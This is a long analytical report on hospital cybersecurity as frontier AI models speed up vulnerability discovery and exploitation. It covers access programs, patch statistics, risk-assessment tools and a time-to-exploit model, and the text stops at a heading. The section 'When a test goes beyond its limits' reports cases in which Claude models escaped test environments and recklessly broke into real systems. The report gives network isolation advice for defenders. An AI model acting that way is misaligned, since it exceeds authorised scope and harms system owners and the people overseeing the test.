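Recovery is more reliable than faster patching because a good backup helps however the attacker got in. Faster patching does nothing about a zero-day, a stolen password or a break-in at a supplier. A hospital can also test its recovery by restoring a server and timing it, but it can't easily measure how many attacks its new agent would have stopped.

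Preventing or quickly containing an attack is also the only way to keep patient data private, because stolen data cannot be made private again. It avoids the dangerous first days of an outage as well. Neprash and colleagues found higher mortality among patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began, and a three-day recovery may come too late for some of them. Practiced downtime procedures could help those patients, but nobody has shown how many of the additional deaths they would prevent.

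OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary advantage while the strongest models remain restricted, and that they should use it to find and fix weaknesses now. OpenAI sells such models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also lists weak access controls and underfunded recovery among the old problems that need attention. A hospital can still work on those problems if it can't get a restricted model or has nobody to run one.

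For the 40-bed hospital, Dresen's approach is the better starting point. Its two employees can't keep up with an agent that works all night, but they can require a second proof of identity for remote logins, keep an offline backup and rehearse running the hospital on paper for a week. After that, the most useful addition would be software that automatically isolates office computers, where false alarms do little harm. A large health system with staff on duty around the clock can reasonably automate more, provided it first tests its defensive agent in a mode that only logs what it would have done. After a month, doctors and nurses could review the log and mark the disconnections that would have endangered a patient.

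## Using frontier models to find and fix a hospital's own weaknesses

A hospital can use a frontier model much as an attacker would, to search its own systems for security holes. CHAI's offensive playbook will probably focus mainly on this. Searching now takes little effort, so most of the work is in checking the model's findings and getting the holes fixed. Hospitals also run a lot of software that only its maker can fix.

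### From a suspected flaw to a repair

The overview of OpenAI's *Daybreak* program divides the work into five steps: listing the systems, searching them, confirming each suspected flaw, finding out who is responsible for it, and repairing it and checking the repair. A hospital should add a first step, getting written permission from someone with authority over the systems.

Suppose a former employee of the 40-bed hospital wrote a small program that copies laboratory results into the patient records. The IT manager gives a model the program's code and the firewall settings. According to the model's output, the program runs instructions from any computer on the network without requiring a password. To check whether this is true, the manager sets up a copy of the program with invented patients and tests whether it runs an instruction sent from another machine without a password.

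The manager then adds a password check, makes sure ordinary results still get through, and installs the new version during the nightly maintenance hour. Finally, the manager sends the same instruction again, which should now fail. This last test is easy to forget, but without it the hospital doesn't know whether the change fixed the weakness.

The hospital could do all this because it owned the code. For most of its systems it would need help.

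| What the model examines | What the hospital can do itself | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, firewall rules and other settings | Search, confirm and correct | Settings that a supplier manages |
| Programs the hospital wrote | Search, confirm and repair | Very little |
| Open-source programs | Search the code and block access to the flawed part | A lasting fix, usually from volunteer maintainers |
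| Commercial software on the hospital's servers | Check versions and settings, and block access | Permission to take the program apart, and the patch |
| Medical devices | Limit their connections | The patch, and confirmation that the device still works safely |
| A supplier's online service | Check its own accounts and settings | Permission to test, and every repair |

The top row is the best place for most hospitals to start. A model can compare a list of accounts with a list of current employees, or find a firewall rule that lets the billing office reach the MRI scanner, without seeing any source code. Such a search would also turn up the old administrator passwords that Fortified found almost everywhere. Hospitals don't need a restricted model for this work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets out who may use its models for advanced security work, allows anyone to use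 the generally available models to review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts.

Searching purchased software for weaknesses is harder because many licenses forbid customers to take a program apart, and an online service also holds other customers' data. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* limits the company's searches of closed-source software to cases where it has authorization, and a hospital should follow the same rule. If a hospital finds a flaw in a supplier's product, it can block access, send the supplier a description that lets an engineer reproduce the problem, and wait for a reply. Setting a deadline for that reply in the purchase contract would shorten the wait.

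Early results suggest that control over the code matters. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used its code-scanning product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually need volunteers. That explanation is plausible, but the two rates can't be compared because Anthropic didn't publish how many flaws the businesses found. Hospitals are mostly in the weaker position because they can't write the repairs themselves.

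Hospitals therefore gain most when their suppliers search for weaknesses. Brent Lamm, the chief information officer of UNC Health, told Becker's Hospital Review that his staff were coordinating with key suppliers that were preparing updates based on their work with the new models.

### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their best cyber models, so the searches for weaknesses that a hospital can run depend partly on which access programs admit it. Press reports put the number of first participants in Project Glasswing at either 40 or about 50, apparently depending on whether they counted the 11 launch partners that Anthropic lists separately.

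In spring 2026, hospital executives complained that health care was missing from Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, lists health care among the industries that "weren't well represented" at first and announces about 150 new participants, including some from health care. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name them.

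The new health care members are more likely to be suppliers than hospitals. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than any hospital system treats. Choosing suppliers probably helps hospitals anyway, because hundreds of them benefit when a company fixes a flaw in its patient record software, while a mistake Duke finds in its own firewall settings matters only to Duke.

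Makers of industrial control equipment shared the hospitals' grievance, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). That dispute also matters to hospitals because such equipment runs their ventilation and backup power.

Hospitals can also lose access to a model. Anthropic switched off its Mythos models in June because of export controls. Two weeks later, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company had needed that permission to restore them for selected organizations. A procedure in the playbook that works with only one company's model could fail if that model became unavailable.

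OpenAI's equivalent has two levels. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with the company's mainstream models, while Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive work. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces and promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support. Water and power companies, local governments, community banks and nonprofits have priority. The announcement mentions health systems only near the end.

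Many US hospitals could still qualify because they are nonprofits or county-owned. OpenAI is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an information-sharing center for state and local bodies. Its members include public hospitals, but the pilot starts with water systems and other public agencies. OpenAI aims to use up the $1 billion within six months, by about March 2027. The 40-bed hospital would do well to register now instead of waiting for CHAI's playbook.

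Anthropic does not put hospitals first either. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) introduced a program that sends models and engineers to operators of critical infrastructure, starting with power, water, transportation and government systems. A June 2 presidential order called on federal agencies to help rural hospitals, among others, get AI security tools, according to S&P Global. So far, the order has had little visible effect on hospitals' place in the two companies' published priorities.

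### The terms in December 2026

Since October, most hospitals that want Anthropic's restricted models have had to apply through its verification program. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, and the program loosens those blocks at three levels (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Members of Project Glasswing move to the highest level.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main conditions |
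|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Identity check and multifactor authentication |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Proof of an experienced testing team, background checks, controls on outbound network traffic |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organizations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government |

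Defense Access would cover most of what a hospital needs, and Anthropic aims to answer applications in two days. But applicants must confirm that they use multifactor authentication, which many small providers have struggled to adopt. From December 15, they will need phishing-resistant authentication, such as physical security keys. The 40-bed hospital may have to buy keys for its two IT staff before it can apply. The requirement is useful because the hospital should have them anyway.

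The small hospital should also consider a separate account, with its own application, for its two IT employees. On Anthropic's Team plan, an approval applies to every user, so doctors and billing clerks who share the plan with the IT staff would also get a model with fewer cyber safeguards.

Red Team Access is realistic for a health system like Duke but hardly realistic for a rural hospital. An in-house team needs a named leader, evidence of past work or professional certificates, and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. The firm needs another approval to serve customers, and its own staff must review everything the customer receives. A hospital hiring such a firm should ask to see both approvals. Several small hospitals could share one firm, which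 would be cheaper than each learning to run the tests itself.

Data retention is a particular problem for hospitals. Anthropic keeps data from users in the program to watch for misuse, unless an organization has an exemption. Network logs, error messages and screenshots can contain patients' names, and US privacy law generally requires a contract before an outside company handles such data for a hospital. Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida told Becker's that these contracts already slow health care purchases. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by giving the model only code, settings and invented patient data.

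Publicly owned hospitals may have another way to get access to a frontier model. Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for government customers, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (November 30, 2026). It is unclear whether a county hospital counts as public sector for this purpose.

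### How many flaws the searches found, and how many people fixed

One month into Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post citing Anthropic's announcement, reports that the partners' verified findings had reached 129,000 by October. Anthropic has not published how many of these have been fixed.

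In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws reported in the early results had a patch and that Anthropic was in effect asking people to trust it. Anthropic now publishes a running count for open-source software, but the complaint still stands for the partners' own software.

| Stage | Flaws, as of November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
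| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2% of all candidates. Not every row is a subset of the one before it, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The low figure partly reflects a shortage of people to check the findings. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) called human capacity to validate findings the bottleneck.

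VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 repairs, only 15 of them since early September. Patrick Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that this is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The count of 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair, even if the maintainer never replied, so it is the better measure of how many flaws have a patch. As Cornelißen points out, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and so has a reason to present the results unfavorably.

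VulnCheck's point about quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as minor and were still assessing nine. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. These findings are compatible with outside firms confirming 94% of reviewed candidates as real, since a real flaw can still be minor or a duplicate. But a hospital shouldn't prioritize its repairs by the model's own ratings.

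OpenAI's open-source effort is smaller than Anthropic's, but maintainers have accepted patches for a larger share of the issues it found. Across 65 projects, OpenAI's models and human experts identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches. Maintainers accepted 458 of those patches, equal to about 24% of the issues, compared with 12% for Anthropic. OpenAI's partners write and test a patch before they approach the maintainer, which could explain much of the difference. However, the two companies count issues differently, and OpenAI may have picked easier projects. Cornelißen's own project, which checks every finding before reporting it, says maintainers fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The project has an obvious interest in that comparison and the sample is small, but all three results are consistent with the idea that careful checking gets more flaws repaired.

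Attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws weren't very dangerous. It could also mean that defenders found them first and closed them in time, which was the purpose of the project. The flaws have been public for only a few months, so the share may rise.

The main lesson for a hospital is to search narrowly. If a model searched all the 40-bed hospital's systems and found 200 possible weaknesses, one employee would need ten weeks to check them at two hours each. A search limited to the login page, the firewall and the administrator accounts might produce 20, which would take one week to check. The model's cost is small by comparison. At the prices Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April, reading 20 million tokens and writing one million would cost $625.

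### Do hospitals have a temporary advantage?

On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the text of the letter, calls this period "the defenders' window". OpenAI had made a similar case in April, when it urged democratic societies to turn a "temporary capability lead" into a lasting advantage, and returned to the argument in a policy paper in October.

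The argument is that defenders get the strongest models first and can use them to find weaknesses that have built up over many years, then repair those weaknesses before attackers have equally good models. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman explains that the company restricted its models' cyber abilities to trusted defenders for this reason, but adds that other companies have since released open-weight models with such abilities.

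The security researcher Jake Williams told CPO Magazine that the AI companies have a conflict of interest, but he accepts that AI is changing cybersecurity. The better test is whether the dates work for an organization that is slow to fix weaknesses.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. A hospital that then installed the patch within the Australian agency's four-week limit would have fixed the flaw about six weeks after the supplier learned of it, well before attackers could get similar capabilities from open-weight models. But the weaknesses at Fortified's clients have been open for 345 days on average, and a hospital that slow would still have the flaw several months after attackers had those capabilities.

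Even the six weeks are optimistic, because maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws when Anthropic calculated its average, and the ones they leave until later will probably take longer. However, newer models can extend defenders' lead. If the usual lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had an open-weight equivalent by early November, but by then vetted defenders had Mythos 5.1. Defenders could stay ahead for years, but a hospital benefits only if it repairs its systems before attackers get equivalent models.

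A more serious objection is that finding flaws can at first make a hospital less safe if it is slow to install patches. Attackers can study any patch to learn where the flaw was. Anthropic tested how quickly Mythos Preview could turn published patches for Firefox and Windows into attacks, and shared the results with Axios. For the core of Windows, the model produced a first demonstration within 31 minutes and eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took under six hours. So when a Glasswing partner patches an old flaw that no criminal knew about, hospitals that install the patch are safer, but those that take months to do so are more exposed in the meantime than they were before.

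The searches still make sense, since attackers with good models would find many of the same flaws on their own and tell nobody. But hospitals benefit unevenly. A supplier can fix its online service for every customer at once, while publicizing a flaw in an MRI scanner that nobody can patch only makes the flaw more widely known.

Hospitals may have less time to install patches from January, when Anthropic plans to cut the period before it publishes details of serious flaws to 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The usual limit has been 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears. If a supplier took 20 of the 30 days to write a patch, a hospital might have ten days to install it. But Anthropic could still allow extra time after a patch, and the shorter period should make suppliers work faster.

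The open letter sensibly recommends that when organizations can't patch a system without disrupting essential services, they put other protections in place and check that those protections work. Blocking a scanner's connection to the billing office, for example, takes an afternoon. This is probably the best use a hospital can make of a temporary lead over attackers, because it can have a model list the dangerous connections this month and close most of them, even if the patches take until summer. The signatories also want governments to give hospitals authorized testing and hands-on help, which would matter more to a 40-bed hospital than access to a stronger model.

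So far the window has helped less than its supporters hoped. In October, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities, but added that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### When a test goes beyond its limits

A model that searches for security holes can break into something its user never meant to test. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a July 30 disclosure of three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and got into real systems. Anthropic covered a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt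 to hide their actions.

These were demanding tests of hacking ability, and a model that reviews a hospital's firewall settings has much less opportunity to do harm. But a hospital that asks a model to simulate an attack on its systems creates nearly the same situation. Its test copy of the laboratory system may have a forgotten connection to the real one. If the only safeguard is a sentence telling the model that the patients are invented, the model could change a real patient's results.

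The barrier therefore has to be in the network. The hospital should run break-in tests on a separate copy of its systems with no route to the internet or the live systems, except for one controlled connection to the model. The copy also needs its own passwords, because an agent that finds a working password there may well try it elsewhere. In the Hugging Face break-in, Brockman writes, OpenAI's models combined unknown flaws with login details that had leaked onto the internet. Before the test starts, a person should try to reach an outside website and a live server from the copy, and both attempts should fail.

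Some weaknesses appear only on the live network, such as a firewall that doesn't enforce its own rules. To find these, the hospital can let the model read settings and suggest checks for an employee to carry out. Old medical devices can freeze when they receive unexpected messages, so clinical staff need to agree to even a harmless-looking scan of a ward.

Written limits let the hospital tell when a test has gone wrong. One page would be enough for the 40-bed hospital. It would list the addresses of the machines the model may access and the hours of the test, and forbid the model to delete data, overload a system or contact any supplier. It would also name the employee who watches the test and can cut the connection, and the nurse to call if a clinical system behaves oddly. If the model finds real patient data, the employee would stop the test and find out how the data got there.

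Anthropic requires outbound network controls and advance approval of each test for Red Team Access. It doesn't list these requirements for Defense Access, which most hospitals that apply will get. CHAI could address this by including a sample permission form in the offensive playbook, along with instructions for checking that the test copy is isolated.

### AI tools that nobody monitors

Hospitals would be adding these security tools to the kind of AI products that health care firms already fail to monitor, as Geller reported in November. A program that writes up doctors' visits or answers patients' messages may have access to thousands of records. If an intruder takes it over, the traffic can look like normal use.

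An unmonitored security tool is especially risky because its files may list the hospital's unrepaired flaws, and an intruder who found that list wouldn't have to search for them. The hospital should store the results where ordinary accounts can't read them, give the tool a login that expires when the test ends, and keep a record of its actions where the tool can't alter it. Someone also has to read that record. If the hospital's two IT staff don't have time, a quarterly test by an outside firm would be safer than an agent that runs every night.

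A model could also go through purchase records, software lists and network logs to find every AI product the hospital uses, including those a department bought without telling IT. An employee would record what data each product can reach, who is responsible for it and how to switch it off. The hospital could do this with a generally available model, and the review would probably find that some products have access they never needed.

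## Measuring a hospital's exposure to AI-assisted attacks

CHAI has said less about its risk assessment tool than about either playbook. It has announced the tool's name and deadline but no questions, scoring method or sample result.

CHAI developed another tool, its Risk Categorization Tool, in stages. Hospitals use it to rate an AI product as low, medium or high risk before they deploy it. The first version, from late 2025, covered only patient safety. The second added technology and data a few months later, and members then tried the tool on examples such as AI scribes, which write up doctors' visits. CHAI (2026) presented the third version on September 2. If the cybersecurity group works the same way, its first tool may be narrow, with wider versions following in 2027.

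The two tools would measure different things. A hospital could deploy only low-risk AI products and still have an unpatched login page that an attacker's AI agent finds.

### How an assessment works

The imaginary 40-bed hospital would start by listing its systems, including those that suppliers run. For each system, it would identify what could go wrong, then estimate how likely that is and how much harm it would do. It would then subtract the risk that its existing protections remove. Assessors call what remains the *residual risk*, and the hospital would deal with the largest residual risks first.

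With invented figures, three entries might look like this:

| Problem | Chance per year without protections | Share that protections prevent | Days of disrupted care | Expected days lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the outside laboratory company | 8% | 0% | 10 | 0.80 |
| Ransomware through the remote login | 6% | 50% | 21 | 0.63 |
| Malware on the MRI scanner | 5% | 90% | 10 | 0.05 |

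Based on these figures, the hospital should first arrange for a second laboratory. Suppose that faster exploits double the chance of ransomware through the login, while the risk from the laboratory company stays the same because it patches within hours. The login's figure then rises to 1.26 days, the highest on the list. CHAI's tool would be useful if it helped hospitals notice changes like this.

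Few hospitals can estimate such percentages, so most tools use scores. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry Cybersecurity Sector Mapping and Risk Toolkit (SMART)* (2025) includes a worked example of a hospital that can no longer order supplies. Its team scores the harm to business, finances, safety and regulatory standing at 5, 5, 5 and 4, an average of 4.75. It scores the probability at 4 and management's lack of confidence at 5, an average of 4.5. Multiplying the two averages gives an exposure of 21.375. The team scores the hospital's protections separately, at 2.4, and plots both numbers on a chart instead of subtracting one from the other.

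The three decimal places suggest more precision than the method has. Management's confidence makes up half of the probability score, so if the same managers had felt confident and entered a 1, the exposure would have dropped to about 11.9 even though the supplier would have been just as likely to fail.

Tools also differ in how they combine likelihood and harm. The federal health department (HHS) suggests averaging the two in its guidance, according to Otava's *Nine Components of a HIPAA Risk Analysis*. On a five-point scale, a rare catastrophe (likelihood 1, harm 5) and a moderate problem (3 and 3) both score 3. If a hospital multiplies them instead, the catastrophe scores 5 and the moderate problem scores 9. Neither method is clearly right, and a hospital that switches between them could reorder its priorities without any change in its security.

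### The risk analysis the law requires

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, already requires US hospitals to conduct a risk analysis. The compliance company Compliancy Group lists six elements of this analysis, similar to the steps above: collecting data, documenting threats and vulnerabilities, assessing current protections, and determining the likelihood, the impact and the level of risk.

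HIPAA Journal explains that the rule does not prescribe a method. A hospital must document its analysis but can choose the format, according to IDX's *Risk Analysis*. The rule also sets no fixed timetable. Otava reports that HHS recommends a new analysis when an organization adopts new technology. That advice concerns the hospital's own technology. A new model used by attackers could change the risk more than a new scheduling program would, but it is less obvious that it should prompt a new analysis.

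The analysis covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data. AI-assisted attacks can threaten all three, so a hospital can include them, but the required elements don't address them separately. The analysis could leave out equipment that holds no patient data, such as the ventilation controllers that surgeons depend on for clean air.

The health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule. It began a campaign against missing or poor risk analyses in October 2024, and NetSec.news' *Updated Version of Security Risk Assessment Tool Introduced by HHS* reports 10 penalties since then. The first went to a county ambulance authority in Oklahoma, so small organizations can be penalized too. One failing the article describes is basing the analysis on a partial or outdated list of equipment.

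The *Security Risk Assessment Tool* is a free program for doing the analysis from ONC, the technology office of the federal health department (HHS). It is meant for small and medium providers and may not suit larger ones. According to ASTP/ONC (2025), the same office under its newer name, the answers stay on the user's computer and the program sends nothing to HHS. An IT manager can therefore record an unpatched server without disclosing it to the agency that issues the fines.

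### Federal goals, RISC 2.0 and the supplier maps

The federal Cybersecurity Performance Goals for health care are a voluntary list of 20 practices. In October, ASPR (2026) named multifactor authentication, an equipment inventory, timely patching and incident planning as the controls that reduce risk most. All four would help against an attacker with a frontier model, but ASPR's summary does not define "timely" as a number of days.

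Hospitals can check themselves against the goals with RISC 2.0, ASPR's free online toolkit for assessing risks to health facilities. Early in 2026 ASPR added a cybersecurity module, in which users answer questions about their policies, protections and practices. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the questions correspond to the 20 goals and to 206 items in NIST's general security framework. The results show where a hospital falls short of recommended practice. The toolkit also lets health systems compare their sites and ranks threats and vulnerabilities across them, according to *How Hospital Leaders Can Use HHS' Updated Cybersecurity Toolkit to Strengthen Resilience* (Asser, 2026).

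More than 3,500 health systems use the RISC 2.0 toolkit, according to ASPR's *New Cybersecurity Module in RISC 2.0 Toolkit* (2026), but the agency doesn't say how many have completed the cybersecurity module. For other hazards, the toolkit combines a hospital's answers with data from 14 national databases, including one on earthquakes. ASPR mentions no comparable data on how often attackers break into hospitals with particular weaknesses, and such data would go out of date much faster than earthquake records.

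The Health Sector Coordinating Council's SMART toolkit deals with suppliers. It includes 17 maps of processes such as dialysis, laboratory work and insurance claims. A hospital adapts the relevant maps and adds the suppliers it uses at each step. The public versions omit most details because the council feared that attackers could use them to plan disruption, but hospitals can request the full maps.

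The hospital then takes one supplier at a time and imagines learning at 4 p.m. on a Friday that the supplier's service has failed completely. It assumes that the outage will last weeks or months, that the contract offers no remedy, and that no government help is coming. In the toolkit's example, the hospital has about two days of supplies and substitutes for only an eighth of the items it buys, so its distributor becomes a priority. The outside warehouse is not a priority because the hospital could switch to direct deliveries.

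This exercise may stay useful longer than the other assessments. It begins after the supplier has failed, so its results don't depend on whether an AI agent, a human or a storm caused the failure. For the same reason, it can't be used to estimate whether AI has made failure more likely.

| Assessment | What the hospital does | What it gets | AI-assisted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA risk analysis | Rates threats to electronic patient data | A documented list of risks | The hospital can add it as a threat |
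| Performance goals | Adopts up to 20 practices | A checklist | No separate measure |
| RISC 2.0 cybersecurity module | Answers questions about its security | Scores against the goals and NIST's framework | No separate measure in ASPR's descriptions |
| SMART toolkit | Imagines losing each supplier | A list of critical suppliers | No estimate of likelihood from AI |

The council says it did not treat AI as a separate part of its maps, though hospitals can mark suppliers' products that contain AI. Marking them would help hospitals find the AI tools they depend on but would not provide information about attackers' models. CHAI could fill this gap with a short supplement to RISC 2.0, so that hospitals would not have to answer the same 200-odd questions again.

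### What a shorter time to exploit does to the risk

A simple model shows what such a supplement might calculate. Suppose an attacker can use a flaw from the day a working exploit exists until the day the hospital installs the patch. The chance of compromise is then

P = 1 − exp(−λ × *d*)

where *d* is the patching time minus the time to exploit, both counted in days from when the flaw becomes known. If the patch comes first, *d* is zero. The rate λ (lambda) describes how likely a break-in is on each exposed day. At λ = 0.002, the chance is about 1 in 500 a day. The hospital gets through one day safely with a probability of about 0.998, and through 30 days with a probability of 0.998 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 94.2%. That leaves a 5.8% chance of compromise.

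| Time to exploit | Patching time | Days exposed | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 days | 30 | 5.8% |
| 1 day | 60 days | 59 | 11.1% |
| 1 day | 30 days | 29 | 5.6% |
| 30 days | 5 days | 0 | 0% |
| 1 day | 5 days | 4 | 0.8% |

Cutting the time to exploit from 30 days to one nearly doubles the risk for a hospital that patches in 60 days. Halving the hospital's patching time brings the risk back to roughly its earlier level. One day is a reasonable assumption, since frontier models have produced some exploits within hours. The last two rows describe the 40-bed hospital, which used to finish patching before an exploit existed and is now exposed for four days.

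The value of λ is invented and probably too high for a typical flaw. A hospital with ten such flaws a year, each exposed for 30 days, would have a 45% yearly chance of compromise. That looks far too high beside the FBI's 460 ransomware reports from all of US health care in 2025, even though some victims don't report attacks and some break-ins never lead to ransomware. Criminals ignore most flaws and attack a few heavily, so a useful tool would need different rates for different flaws.

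The model's most doubtful assumption is that λ stays constant. If AI agents let a gang try twice as many hospitals, λ could rise to 0.004. A hospital that had cut its patching time to 30 days would then have an 11% chance of compromise, about the same as before it sped up. To get back to 5.8%, it would have to patch within 16 days. The hospital association AHA (2026) lists an FBI report of November 13 on attackers weaponizing ARTEX, an open-source AI agent. This is some evidence that criminals are adopting agents, but it can't show how much λ has changed.

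AI could also concentrate the risk in the first days after an exploit appears. Suppose agents try every exposed login page within a week, so that λ is 0.01 for seven days and 0.0005 afterwards. With a one-day time to exploit, the risk would be 9.2% if a hospital patched in 60 days, 7.8% if it patched in 30, and 3.9% if it patched in five. Halving the patching time from 60 days to 30 would therefore achieve little, and a hospital that assumed a constant rate would greatly overestimate the benefit.

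The model also fails for zero-days, because exposure begins before the flaw becomes known and no patching schedule can remove that early period. If attackers have an exploit 20 days before the flaw becomes known and the hospital patches it 30 days after, the exposure lasts 50 days and the risk is 9.5% at the original λ.

Protections other than patches mostly lower λ. If the hospital accepted remote logins only from approved addresses and this stopped four out of five attacks, λ would fall from 0.002 to 0.0004. With a 60-day patching time and a one-day time to exploit, the risk would then be 2.3%, less than half its risk if it patched in 30 days and changed nothing else. A tool that scored only patching speed would not account for this cheaper option.

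### Weaknesses of self-assessment

All of these tools depend on what hospitals know and are willing to write down. An IT manager might report in good faith that the hospital uses multifactor authentication, because every employee does, but forget the MRI manufacturer's login account, even though an attacker could get in through that account alone.

Hospitals also can't assess equipment they don't know they have. The SMART toolkit cites an earlier survey in which 91% of hospitals and similar organizations monitored the devices on their networks, but only 52.6% had an inventory of personal devices. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Q2 2026 Report* (2026) lists a planned analysis of hospital cybersecurity that may show whether these figures have improved. The unmonitored AI products that Geller described add to the problem.

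CHAI could reduce these errors by asking for records instead of opinions. For example, it could ask "How many days did your last five urgent patches take?" instead of "Do you patch promptly?", which is easy to answer with a yes. Someone would have to look up the dates, and the answers could go straight into a calculation like the one above. For a hospital with two IT staff, finding five dates is also quicker than answering a long questionnaire.

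A more basic weakness is the lack of evidence that the scores predict break-ins. ASPR explains how its module scores answers against recommended practices, but its descriptions don't compare those scores with later break-ins. Following the recommendations probably reduces risk, but a hospital that scores 80 isn't necessarily safer than one that scores 70, especially if the first has an exposed login page and the second is missing some written policies.

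Privacy makes such evidence harder to collect. The government's Security Risk Assessment Tool keeps answers on the user's computer, which encourages honesty but prevents HHS from comparing them with later breaches. CHAI will also have to choose between keeping answers private and collecting them. It could let hospitals share anonymous scores voluntarily, though better-run hospitals might be more likely to agree.

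The scores would also go out of date quickly. The SMART task group started in April 2024 and published its toolkit 18 months later, which is a reasonable pace for mapping how hospitals order supplies but too slow for tracking what AI models can do. CHAI should have each hospital enter its own patching times and exposed systems, and CHAI itself should update the assumed time to exploit every few months. A hospital could then see its risk rise after the release of a new model without filling in the form again.

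### What would show that CHAI's tool works

Praise from users would be weak evidence that the Risk Categorization Tool works, and the three people who praise it in CHAI's announcement all took part in the work group.

CHAI could test the assessment early by having two employees at the same hospital complete it separately. If one gets "low risk" and the other "high", the questions are too vague. CHAI could run this test at 20 hospitals in a few weeks, and should include some where the person answering isn't a security specialist.

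CHAI could also compare scores with authorized break-in tests. Testers who hadn't seen the scores would attack copies of the hospitals' systems with the same model and the same time limit. If the scores are accurate, the testers should get further at hospitals with poor scores. This would test the part of the tool that concerns AI most directly, but it would be expensive. It also wouldn't measure how well a hospital responds to an attack, because no staff would be watching the copies.

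Checking whether a score predicts real attacks is the strongest test of it, but also the slowest. Suppose that in a year, 10% of hospitals with poor scores and 5% of those with good scores suffer a serious attack. With 100 hospitals in each group, CHAI would expect ten serious attacks in the first group and five in the second, and that difference could easily arise by chance. CHAI would need about 430 hospitals per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It might find enough among its 218 member health systems, but hospitals in one system often share a network, so they aren't fully independent cases.

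Even a tool that predicts attacks well may not prevent any if hospitals don't act on its results. CHAI could test whether they do by randomly choosing half of a group of volunteer hospitals to get the tool in January and giving it to the other half in July. Just before July, an outside firm would scan all the volunteers, with their permission, and count unpatched systems exposed to the internet. If the January group had no fewer of these than the July group, CHAI would need to change the tool before recommending it more widely.

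## Existing guidance and what would make hospitals follow the new playbooks

Hospitals already have more free security guidance than a small IT department could easily read. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) lists 37 publications from its cybersecurity working group since 2019. At one a week, the IT manager at the imaginary 40-bed hospital would need more than eight months to read them all. CHAI's playbooks therefore have to offer something the other guides lack. Hospitals also need a reason to follow the playbooks, because nobody can penalize a hospital for ignoring CHAI.

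### The claim to be first

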